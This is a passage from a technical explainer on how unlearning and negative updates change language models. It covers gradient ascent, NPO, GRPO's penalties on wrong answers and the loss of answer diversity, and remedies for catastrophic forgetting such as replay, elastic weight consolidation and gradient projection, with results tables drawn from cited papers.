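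It is hard to say how accurate the predictions are. Su and colleagues report rank correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent on subject areas left out of the predictor's training, but only 0.54 in a control experiment on Llama-3.1-8B that they describe as using the same procedure. The correlations in that experiment were 0.56 for NPO and 0.59 for UNDIAL. Using only the distance and similarity between the average embeddings gave 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL, so the extra features helped only for the first two.

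Such predictions can help developers decide which forget sets to examine first, but they don't replace testing after unlearning. The predictors estimate perplexity, not the share of correct answers. Results also depend heavily on the unlearning method. Gradient ascent raised perplexity on the forget sets 12.85-fold in Qwen2.5-7B, while NPO and UNDIAL raised it no more than 1.65-fold in either model.

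### Which changes count as damage

Knowledge holes and the leakage ratio measure damage against the original model, while the leverage formula measures it against a retrained one. Neither comparison is enough if developers keep fine-tuning the model after unlearning, because fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge but also teaches new skills, and both change the model's predictions.

Some defences simulate such fine-tuning in advance and train the model to keep the forgotten answers suppressed afterwards. Li, Tao and colleagues point out in *Not All Change Is Damage* (October 2026) that a model could pass this test by becoming bad at learning anything. One cause is training that pulls the updated model back towards its predictions before the update, which penalises useful learning as if it were damage.

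Their alternative, update-matched unlearning, gives the reference the same update:

1. A copy of the model being defended trains on some of the forgotten answers, and the method records the resulting change in its weights.
2. The method adds this change both to the defended model itself and to a frozen reference, which is the unlearned model without the defence.
3. Training suppresses the forgotten answers in the updated model and keeps its predictions on retained text close to the updated reference's.

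The update then affects both sides of the comparison equally, so only changes caused by the defence count as damage. Li and colleagues show that the gradient for the old reference equals the gradient for the matched reference plus a term that pulls predictions on retained text back to what they were before the update. When defence training starts, the defence has not yet changed anything, so the gradient for the matched reference is zero and only the unwanted pull remains.

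They tested both references on TOFU with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, starting from gradient ascent combined with retain training. In the table, the retained score is the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers about retained authors. To measure recovery, they retrained the model on a tenth of the eligible forgotten questions and tested it on the others. The recovery score is the highest overlap with the forgotten answers. The last column shows accuracy after fine-tuning the model to sort news stories by topic.

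| Training | Retained score | Recovery | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.4 | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| Defence with the old reference | 93.1 | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Defence with the matched reference | 92.9 | 25.0 | 85.2% |

Both references preserved existing answers and resisted recovery about equally well, so neither test would have revealed the damage to learning. Lowering the weight on the old reference improved learning but also let more forgotten knowledge return. The matched reference still gave better accuracy on the new task at all four weights tested.

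Part of the gain over no defence comes from how Li and colleagues chose which version of the model to release. They tested how well candidates learned the same news task, using separate examples. Without that selection, the matched reference reached 82.4%, about the same as no defence, and the old reference reached 76.2%. The full method also improved results for this model by 0.9 to 1.3 points on three tasks not used in the selection.

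### Updating only some weights

Most of the remedies so far allow damage and then try to repair it with retained data. Disruption masking aims to prevent the damage by blocking the harmful part of each update. The method, described in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025), computes the gradients of the unlearning loss and the retain loss for every weight. It applies the unlearning update only to weights where the two gradients have the same sign.

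The dot-product rule explains why this should work. A dot product is a sum of products, one for each weight. Weights with matching signs contribute positive products, which lower the retain loss, and the others contribute negative products, which raise it. If the products for three weights are 3, −2 and −1, they sum to zero, so the full step leaves the retain loss unchanged. The masked step updates only the first weight, so it lowers the loss.

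This protection holds only for small steps and only for text that the retain gradient represents. Sondej and colleagues use a running average of that gradient over many batches so that the signs reflect more than the latest examples.

The complete method, MUDMAN, also computes the unlearning gradient on a copy of the model that keeps relearning the forgotten material, and it rescales the gradient so that unlearning does not slow down over time. Sondej and colleagues updated only the first layer of each feed-forward block, because changing several other groups of weights damaged the model's general performance more and made it forget less.

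The researchers tested the method on models with 14 million, 135 million and about one billion parameters, training them to forget either Python code or texts on molecular biology. Because fine-tuning easily reverses most unlearning, they measured forgetting after a fixed period of relearning. To limit damage to other knowledge, they rejected any run that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05 or, in the test of hazardous biology questions, lowered MMLU accuracy by more than one point. They report a 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against simulated relearning. Removing disruption masking eliminated most of that improvement.

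Masking therefore allowed more lasting forgetting within the same limit on measured damage. But when Sondej and colleagues checked for damage in the biology test, they excluded all MMLU questions on biology and health. These subjects are closest to the forgotten material, and both Wybitul and colleagues and Ko and colleagues found substantial damage there with other methods.

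## Penalising wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Developers use negative updates to remove knowledge from a model, as in unlearning, and also to improve its reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that pass the check more likely and those that fail less likely. Researchers disagree about the effect of penalising failures. Some report that it narrows the range of answers a model can give, while others report that training on failures alone raises accuracy and leaves the range intact.

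### A score relative to the group

The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question the model samples a group of answers, often eight. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the answer's score is

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If a fraction q of the group is right, each right answer scores √((1−q)/q) and each wrong one scores −√(q/(1−q)). With six right answers out of eight, the right ones score +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. With two right, the scores are +1.73 and −0.58 respectively. The scores in a group always add to zero. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

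GRPO gives every token in an answer that answer's score. If the answer is wrong, each token gets a gradient ascent step multiplied by the size of the score. Unlike plain gradient ascent, GRPO also limits how far each round of updates pushes a token down. At the usual setting, the loss stops pushing once the token's probability is 20% lower than when the model sampled the answer. This limit resets with each new batch of answers, so the probability can keep falling over the whole run.

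### Correct steps inside wrong answers

A wrong answer often contains mostly correct work. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many primes below 30 are odd. One sampled answer lists the primes correctly but leaves out 29 at the last step, giving 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct list as heavily as the omission. It also penalises correct answers in the wrong format.

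As in DPO, the updates cancel where right and wrong answers open with the same words, in this case because the scores add up to zero. Once the answers differ, penalising the wrong ones can still affect the right ones, because both depend on the same weights. Deng and colleagues extend the similarity analysis of Razin and colleagues to groups of answers, and find that penalising a token does more harm when its hidden state resembles those in the right answers. They use the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases where the right answers gain very little probability or lose some, as preferred responses can in preference training.

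To measure this effect, they applied a single GRPO update for one question at a time to three Qwen and DeepSeek models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, restarting from the original weights each time. Many right answers barely gained probability, and in the DeepSeek model a sizeable share lost probability. When the update left out the penalties for wrong answers, the gains were several times larger for many questions. But over a full training run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, leaving out the penalties reduced average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 41.1% to 39.8%.

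Their remedy weakens the penalty only on the tokens most closely tied to right answers. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 41.1% to 41.9% for that model and from 33.9% to 36.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. The second gain is fragile because it comes entirely from five more correct answers on AMC, a competition with 40 questions. *ResRL* (2026) similarly penalises only the part of a wrong answer's representation that right answers do not share.

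### What sampling from the model changes

GRPO is on-policy: the model writes the wrong answers itself, so training mostly penalises things it tends to say.

Suppose a token with probability p always leads to a wrong answer, and each wrong answer scores −1. Each time the model produces the token, the update lowers its logit by η(1 − p), the full gradient ascent step. The model produces it in only a fraction p of its attempts, so the average fall per attempt is

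η · p · (1 − p).

| Probability of the token | Fall in its logit when sampled | Average fall per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

(The falls are per unit of step size.)

The factor p removes most of the squeezing effect. In the earlier four-token example, the average on-policy step against D, the least likely token, raises A's probability only from 0.70 to 0.701, about as much as an unlikelihood step does. If A is the token that leads to wrong answers, the average step lowers its probability to 0.628 and raises the other three. The step also shrinks as a token's probability approaches 1, so a mistake the model makes 99% of the time is slow to correct. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same factor and consider this slowness an advantage, because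 most near-certain tokens in a wrong answer are ordinary grammar.

The protection has limits. It holds on average, but the one attempt in a hundred that contains D still triggers a full-strength step. And few tokens always lead to failure. Let s(k) be the success rate of attempts that continue with token k, and S the average success rate at that point in the answer. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average change in the logit of k is

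η · p(k) · (s(k) − S).

Suppose a problem has two valid methods. The model picks the first 80% of the time and succeeds in 70% of those attempts, and it picks the second 20% of the time and succeeds in 50%. The average success rate is 66%, so training makes the first method more likely and the second less likely, even though the second often works. After enough updates, the model rarely tries the second method. Sampling from the model protects alternatives from accidental squeezing, but training can still suppress a valid method that does worse than average.

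### Right answers only, wrong answers only

Zhu and colleagues separated the two parts of the training, reinforcing only right answers in one run and penalising only wrong answers in another. In theory, both runs have the same objective. The first maximises the probability of a right answer and the second minimises the probability of a wrong one. These probabilities add up to one, so the exact gradients are identical.

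Positive-only and negative-only training differ in practice because training estimates their gradients from a few samples. If the model samples eight answers to a question and all are right, positive-only training still reinforces whatever wording came up, while negative-only training does nothing. If all eight are wrong, only negative-only training has an effect, making those answers less likely. Negative-only training should therefore preserve more variety on questions the model can mostly solve.

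Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 problems of the MATH dataset and measured its accuracy in a single attempt and the share of problems it answered correctly at least once in 256 attempts. Training that only penalised wrong answers nearly matched GRPO on single-attempt accuracy and fully preserved the 256-attempt share. Training that only rewarded right answers lowered that share by almost six points. In Qwen3-4B, with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off, penalising wrong answers alone raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% that the model already reached with thinking on, while rewarding right answers alone brought no improvement. The model already had the ability, which suits a method that removes errors without supplying examples of success.

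Papers that report narrowing attribute it to the squeezing effect combined with the reinforcement of right answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, describe a loop in which positive updates suppress alternatives that the model did not sample, and squeezing prevents negative updates from restoring them. Unlikely alternatives are then seldom sampled, so they seldom earn a reward that would restore them. *Beyond the Sampled Token* gives a similar account. Both papers also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with negative-only training, so their results can be shown alongside those of Zhu and colleagues. Each cell in the table gives single-attempt accuracy, followed by success over many attempts.

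| Training | Zhu and colleagues, MATH | *Beyond the Sampled Token*, six tests | Wang and colleagues, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2%, 96.9% | 25.8%, 76.4% | 27.7%, 77.0% |
| GRPO | 76.3%, 95.5% | 41.7%, 76.1% | 48.7%, 76.6% |
| Right answers only | 74.1%, 91.2% | 39.5%, 72.5% | – |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7%, 96.9% | 39.5%, 80.3% | 48.6%, 77.4% |
| The paper's own remedy | 76.6%, 96.7% | 43.4%, 80.5% | 50.7%, 78.1% |

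("Many attempts" means 256, except on two of the five tests in the last column, where it means 16.)

The two sides largely agree on the facts for this model. GRPO lowers the score over many attempts by at most 1.4 points, and negative-only training doesn't lower it. Positive-only training did the most damage where the papers tested it. The apparent gain from 76.4% to 80.3% deserves some caution because it comes mainly from two 30-question competition tests, where it amounts to about seven more problems solved.

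The remedies reflect the different diagnoses:

- Zhu and colleagues keep both halves and cut the weight of right answers to a tenth.
- *Beyond the Sampled Token* spreads part of each positive update over the model's top few candidates, and strengthens a penalty only if the penalised token was the top candidate. It does this only at positions where the model is uncertain. Applied to every token, the method reduced single-attempt accuracy by 9.3%.
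- Wang and colleagues accompany each penalty with a pull towards the eight tokens that the original model ranked highest, leaving out the penalised one. The pull on a token is proportional to its current probability, so a token that has almost vanished returns slowly.

### Where GRPO does narrow the range

Other models lost more. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, GRPO reduced Qwen2.5-32B's success rate over 128 attempts from 75.9% to 71.6%, and the remedy raised it to 76.5%. Wang and colleagues report the largest drop, from 55.1% to 43.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their remedy recovered only about three of those eleven points.

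Yet the same Llama model lost nothing under GRPO in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, going from 68.9% to 69.5%. The two papers average over different tests, but both include the 2025 AIME competition, where one records a fall from 30% to 10% and the other from 46.7% to 44.1%. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues trained on competition problems, while *Beyond the Sampled Token* used school mathematics and the easiest level of MATH. When only one of eight answers to a hard question is right, GRPO gives it a score of +2.65, which strongly reinforces a single line of reasoning. If this is the cause, the narrowing comes more from rewarding rare correct answers than from penalising wrong ones.

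Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, report that the effect depends on model size. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on up to 10,000 problems and tested them on five olympiad-level competitions. With 10,000 problems, GRPO lowered average success over 128 attempts from 40.0% to 37.3% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and raised it from 34.7% to 47.3% in the 7-billion-parameter one. They suggest that the smaller model's predictions were more concentrated to begin with, and that GRPO concentrated them further. But the smaller model's single-attempt accuracy did not improve (3.0% before, 2.9% after), so it did not trade variety for accuracy and may have failed to learn.

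The proposed remedy alternates GRPO with short phases that train the model to imitate its own earlier answers, especially unlikely ones. This raised success over 128 attempts to 45.3% and 51.3%. With 5,000 training problems, however, the larger model scored 48.7% with the remedy and 50.7% without it.

None of these comparisons separates squeezing from other causes of lost variety. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on negative updates. The hidden states of a language model tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Rewarding a token in one context therefore raises its probability in many others. Since the model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, rewards make its predictions more confident in general.

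### Which wrong tokens the penalty hits

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of squeezing in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They multiplied the scores of only the most likely or the least likely fifth of tokens by 5 or by 0.2, to strengthen or weaken the updates for those tokens. They then tracked entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Stronger penalties on wrong tokens kept entropy higher when those tokens were likely and lowered it when they were unlikely.

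The four-token example follows this pattern, so both sides describe a real effect. Because the model samples its own answers, most penalties fall on likely tokens, but some fall on unlikely ones. *Beyond the Sampled Token* found that even negative-only training gradually moved probability towards the top candidate, though more slowly than GRPO.

Tang and colleagues based a remedy on this, giving extra weight to likely tokens in wrong answers and unlikely tokens in right ones. They phase out the extra weight during training because performance collapsed when they kept it for too long.

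### When the model rarely succeeds

High entropy does not help a model that has no good alternative answers. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics and on SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The full method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Model and test | Before | Full training | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
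|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.8% | 71.0% | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.5% | 38.6% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 1.5% | 42.6% | 1.5% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logic puzzles | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

Negative-only training achieved most of the possible gain in mathematics but none on the puzzles, even though it kept entropy high on them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method works only where the model is already capable.

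The group scores explain much of this. Both halves push in the same direction on average, but the positive half is stronger by a factor of (1 − q)/q, where q is the model's success rate on the question. On a question the model gets right 40% of the time, that factor is 1.5, so dropping the right answers does little harm. On a puzzle it solves 1.5% of the time, the factor is 66, and dropping the right answers discards nearly everything useful. This also fits the Llama result in mathematics. Wu and colleagues class it as a case of weak ability, but a starting accuracy of 32.5% was enough for negative-only training to work.

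Training can make a model worse if answers are not scored relative to others in their group. *Beyond the Sampled Token* tested the weighting of Zhu and colleagues, which gives right answers a tenth of their normal weight, on logic puzzles with Qwen2.5-7B. Single-attempt accuracy fell from 3.1% to 0.8%, and success over 128 attempts fell from 28.7% to 3.9%. GRPO, which uses group-relative scores, raised them to 34.0% and 48.6%. With fixed rewards, a group of eight wrong answers still receives eight penalties, even though the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones, so much of the training is probably noise.

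The effect of negative-only training depends on more than the model's starting ability. Tang and colleagues found that it harmed a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was already good at mathematics, and that the harm grew as training went on. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without steadily improving, and the model eventually produced garbled characters. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Zhu and colleagues had used, negative-only training only equalled full training over 32 attempts. By contrast, *EAPO* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B was trained on open-ended questions, rewards rose faster with negative samples alone than with positive ones.

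### Longer runs and search agents

The length of training matters too, because the probability a model gives to right answers can fall well before its scores do. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine. In a typical run, the probability of right answers stayed flat until about step 60, then declined slowly until about step 120. The reward was still rising during this decline, so a run stopped at step 100 would have looked healthy. After step 120 the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

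Penalising correct steps in wrong answers is a worse problem when the model uses search. The model begins by writing a search query, and by training step 140 about 60% of wrong answers began with a query that retrieved the same documents as a right answer's query. Training kept penalising these good queries until the model wrote random tokens instead. Entropy rose steeply before this collapse, so the model's predictions became too spread out, which is the opposite of squeezing.

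The remedy adds a penalty whenever the probability of a whole step in an answer falls, and applies it only to the tokens responsible. Across seven question-answering tests, it raised average scores over plain GRPO by a relative 45% for Qwen2.5-3B and 37% for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of that gain may come from avoiding the collapse.

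## How this compares with catastrophic forgetting

Ordinary training on new material can also destroy abilities that nobody meant to change, a problem researchers have studied since the late 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. A network learns a second task and abruptly loses the first, because training changes weights that the first task relied on. Papers on unlearning often use the same term for the damage from gradient ascent. The two kinds of damage share a cause, but they tend to affect different knowledge, and the remedies for one work less well for the other.

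### Two sets of sums

In the classic demonstration of catastrophic forgetting, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network the 17 sums that add one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got them all right, and then taught it the 17 sums that add two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth round. By contrast, people who memorise one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one forget the first list only gradually.

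French attributes catastrophic forgetting largely to overlap between the network's internal representations of old and new material. One early remedy made these representations sparser, with fewer units active for each input. This reduced forgetting, but the network generalised less well to new examples. The entanglement that made biology harder to remove cleanly is the same kind of overlap.

Language models can forget just as fast. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which accuracy on a first task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a second task.

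### Divergence as a predictor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model will forget. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and tested it on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Fine-tuning on example answers improved performance on the new task but substantially lowered the benchmark scores. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores the model's own answers, left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged.

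The best predictor of forgetting was the average, over prompts from the new task, of the KL divergence Σ p₀(k) log(p₀(k)/p(k)), where p₀ is the original model's distribution and p is the trained model's. In a small image classifier, a curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

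*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. That estimate used only 100 examples, which adds noise. Still, a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why the two should be linked.

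They also tested whether penalising wrong answers reduces forgetting, since Lai and colleagues had credited these negative updates with reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting. They compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two trained on the model's own answers and two on answers from other sources, and one method in each pair penalised wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting, and the other two caused more, so the penalties made little difference.

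This result does not cover plain gradient ascent. To penalize wrong answers the model had not generated itself, Shenfeld and colleagues used SimPO, a relative of DPO whose updates shrink once the right answer is clearly more likely than the wrong one. They chose it because negating the loss on wrong answers made training unstable.

### The same rule with the sign reversed

Catastrophic forgetting and the damage from gradient ascent both follow the dot-product rule, but with opposite signs. Training on new text worsens predictions on old text whose gradients conflict with the new ones, while ascent worsens predictions on text whose gradients agree with those of the forget set.

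In McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, 3 + 1 and 3 + 2 look similar but need different answers, so learning one interferes with the other. New material conflicts less with old material when both follow the same regularities. French cites work by McRae and Hetherington in which a network that had first learned a random sample from a highly regular domain no longer forgot catastrophically when it learned more from that domain.

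Passages share grammar and common words, so using gradient ascent to train a model against one passage also makes it worse at predicting others.

The rule can fail for text the model has learned almost perfectly, because the gradient for that text is close to zero and the first-order term nearly vanishes. The change in loss then depends mainly on the curvature of the loss, and near a minimum a step in either direction makes the loss rise. The size of the change in the weights can therefore matter more than the sign of the update.

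### Fading and growing pushes

Learning slows as it nears its target, whereas gradient ascent makes larger updates as the unwanted token becomes less likely. The table shows how much this difference matters over a training run. It assumes a vocabulary of two tokens that start out equally likely, frozen features, a step size of 0.1 and continuous training.

| Probability under descent | Pull on the logit | Steps so far | Probability under ascent | Push on the logit | Steps so far |
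|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 513 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 28 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 5,020 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 40 |

Each further tenfold reduction in the remaining probability takes about ten times as many steps under descent, but only about 12 more steps under ascent. When training goes on too long, descent barely changes the logits, while ascent keeps changing them at nearly full speed.

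Memorised text usually starts at a probability near 0.99, where gradient ascent is also slow. Getting from 0.99 back to 0.5 takes 513 steps, exactly as many as learning took in the other direction. In this small example, ascent undoes learning as expected, but then continues past the point where learning began. In a real model, ascent does not retrace the path even back to that point, because the model learned the text mixed in with everything else.

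Ascent also doesn't specify what should replace the suppressed output, and with a full vocabulary most of the freed probability tends to go to the most likely alternative. Learning can leave a similar choice open. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image classifier, any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit. Compared with reinforcement learning, training on an arbitrary choice among the correct labels caused more forgetting, while training on the choice closest to the original model's predictions caused less. For suppression, the renormalised distribution corresponds to that closest choice.

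### The forget loss with either sign

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, compared gradient ascent and descent on the forget loss using TOFU, the dataset of invented authors. They trained one model on the retain loss minus β times the forget loss (ascent) and another on the retain loss plus β times the forget loss (descent). The descent model stayed stable. At every β they tried, the ascent model lost more utility on questions about the real world and moved further from the reference model than the descent model did.

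This experiment supports only part of the contrast. The model had already learned the forget set, so descent had almost nothing left to learn and its gradient stayed small. Ascent started with a gradient of the same size, which then grew. The experiment therefore shows that when a model already knows the text, ascent changes it more and more while descent barely changes it. It does not show that removing a fact does more harm than learning a new one. Testing that would require using descent on unfamiliar text and comparing the two models after equally large changes in probability. Descent on unfamiliar text can be destructive, as it was with the two sets of sums.

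Huang and colleagues use the stability of descent to unlearn without any ascent. They first train a copy of the model to memorise the forget set even more thoroughly, with a penalty that keeps its predictions on the retain set close to the original's. Then they move the original weights in the opposite direction:

θ(forget) = θ(original) + α · (θ(original) − θ(memorised)).

If memorising raised a weight from 2.0 to 2.1, then α = 4 subtracts four times that increase from the original weight, giving 1.6. This extrapolation builds on work by Ilharco and colleagues on adding and subtracting weight changes. To first order it is gradient ascent, since it moves the weights in the direction opposite to gradient descent. But its gradients all come from an undamaged model and α fixes the distance in advance, whereas ordinary gradient ascent recomputes the gradient on a model it has already damaged.

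The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU and on the news articles in MUSE. The overlap columns measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, and the MUSE columns measure its knowledge of the articles.

| Training | TOFU utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors | MUSE, forgotten | MUSE, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.635 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
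| Retrained model | 0.627 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.632 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Extrapolation, α = 1 | 0.636 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| Extrapolation, α = 4 | 0.650 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| Extrapolation, α = 8 | 0.642 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 49.5 |

On TOFU, gradient ascent lost almost no utility, even though Huang and colleagues scored it after the last of ten passes rather than at its best point. But forgetting was incomplete. The model's answers still overlapped more with the text it was meant to forget than the retrained model's did, so the run apparently ended before the damage became severe. Overlap on the retained authors had already fallen by 0.08. On MUSE, the same method lost all utility.

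Extrapolation preserved nearly all the knowledge the model was meant to keep on both benchmarks up to α = 4. On MUSE, α = 4 also removed knowledge that the retrained model still had, and the result at α = 1 was much closer to that model. On TOFU, forget quality at α = 4 was 0.063, only just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The method relies on the model responding almost linearly to small changes in its weights, an approximation that becomes less accurate as α grows.

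### Replaying old data

The oldest remedy for catastrophic forgetting is replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training. It works because the weights are then optimized for all the tasks at once. Training on a retain set applies the same remedy to unlearning. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) points out that replay's store of examples must grow with the number of tasks.

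But with gradient ascent, there may be no weights that suit both losses, because the forget loss can rise without limit. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B to forget scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the forgotten text, then on the retained text.

| Training | Learning rate 0.000003 | Learning rate 0.000005 |
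|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9%, 65.5% | 78.9%, 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.8%, 14.4% | 9.1%, 6.2% |
| Ascent with retain training | 78.8%, 65.5% | 3.6%, 3.1% |
| Ascent with a divergence penalty | 3.8%, 3.2% | 9.1%, 6.2% |

At the lower learning rate, training on the retained text preserved it perfectly, but the model also kept all the text it was meant to forget. At a rate only two thirds higher, the model lost both the retained text and the text it was meant to forget.

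Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, offer a possible explanation. They study combined ascent and descent near a minimum of the loss, assuming that each example's gradient is zero there and only curvature matters. If the retained and forgotten examples curve the loss in similar directions, the two steps largely cancel and the weights barely move. If the examples are less aligned, or ascent is weighted more heavily, the weights can escape the minimum. They count any escape as successful unlearning, so their theory can predict where forgetting begins but not how much else the model retains.

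It also predicts that examples a model has memorised as noise are easier to forget, but the random strings that Baluta and colleagues tested were harder to forget than ordinary sentences.

Replay protects the examples in the sample and text that resembles them, which still leaves room for knowledge holes near the forgotten material.

### Anchoring the weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues avoid storing old data. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving weights that an earlier task needs:

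loss = new-task loss + Σ (λ/2) · F(i) · (θ(i) − θ*(i))².

Here θ*(i) is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F(i) is the weight's Fisher information, roughly the average squared gradient, which is large if a small change in the weight would alter the old predictions a lot. With λ = 1, moving a weight one unit from θ*(i) adds 5 to the penalty if F(i) is 10 and 0.05 if F(i) is 0.1.

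They tested elastic weight consolidation on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved them better but left the network unable to learn the next task properly. Elastic weight consolidation preserved the earlier tasks and still let the network learn new ones. On ten Atari games, an ordinary network never learned to play more than one at a time, while a network trained with elastic weight consolidation learned several. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the method reduces forgetting in digit recognition, though it makes the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

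When the new task is gradient ascent, the penalty has one advantage over replay, which is that it eventually stops the weights from moving. With frozen features, the ascent gradient on a weight levels off at some constant c, while the penalty's gradient keeps growing as the weight moves away from its original value. The two balance once the weight has moved by c/(λF). But if c/λ = 0.1, a weight with F = 1 moves only 0.1, while a weight with F = 0.01 moves 10. The penalty therefore gives almost no protection to any ability that depends on the second weight but was missing from the data used to estimate F.

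The penalty also treats each weight separately, although predictions depend on combinations of weights. This may be why weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Changes weighted by Fisher information explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, no more than the unweighted changes did. And if biology and medicine depend on the same weight, anchoring it to protect medicine also protects the biology.

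### Penalising divergence

A divergence penalty constrains the model's predictions but leaves its weights free to change. In continual learning, the results of Shenfeld and colleagues suggest applying the penalty to prompts from the new task, which requires no old data. This does not work for unlearning, because the aim is a large divergence from the original model on the forget set. The penalty has to be applied to retained text instead, where it acts much like replay.

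The penalty constrains more at each position than replay does, because it covers the full distribution over tokens and not only the correct one. But in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, adding the penalty to ascent lowered retained accuracy at the lower learning rate and made no difference at the higher one. It helped slightly in shorter series of six requests, at a learning rate of 0.00003. Retained accuracy there was 41.5% with the penalty, 36.1% with ascent alone and 64.0% with ordinary retain training.

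This kind of penalty can also block useful learning if its reference model is out of date, as the experiments on update-matched unlearning showed.

### Projecting the gradient

Projection methods remove the harmful part of an update before applying it. Disruption masking is a coarse version that works weight by weight. *How Hard Can It Be?* treats each step as an optimisation problem, minimising the retain loss while raising the forget loss by at least Q and keeping the step no longer than R.

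If a plain descent step on the retain set raises the forget loss by at least Q, the method takes that step. Otherwise, it moves along the forget gradient just far enough to raise the forget loss by Q. It then uses the rest of the permitted step length to lower the retain loss, using only the part of the retain gradient perpendicular to the forget gradient.

The paper also shows when harm is unavoidable. Let s be Q divided by the largest increase in the forget loss that a step of length R could produce. Every permitted step raises the retain loss if the cosine between the two gradients exceeds √(1 − s²). If a step must achieve 60% of the possible increase, this threshold is 0.8. If it must achieve only 10%, the threshold is 0.995, so harm is unavoidable only when the gradients point in almost the same direction.

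This guarantee covers only a single small step and the average loss on the retained examples. Loss on individual examples can still rise while the average stays the same, and small errors add up over many steps. Projection also does little when the model already fits the retain set well, because the retain gradient is then close to zero and mostly noise. In the digit experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a projection method was furthest from the retrained model.

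### Erased or out of reach

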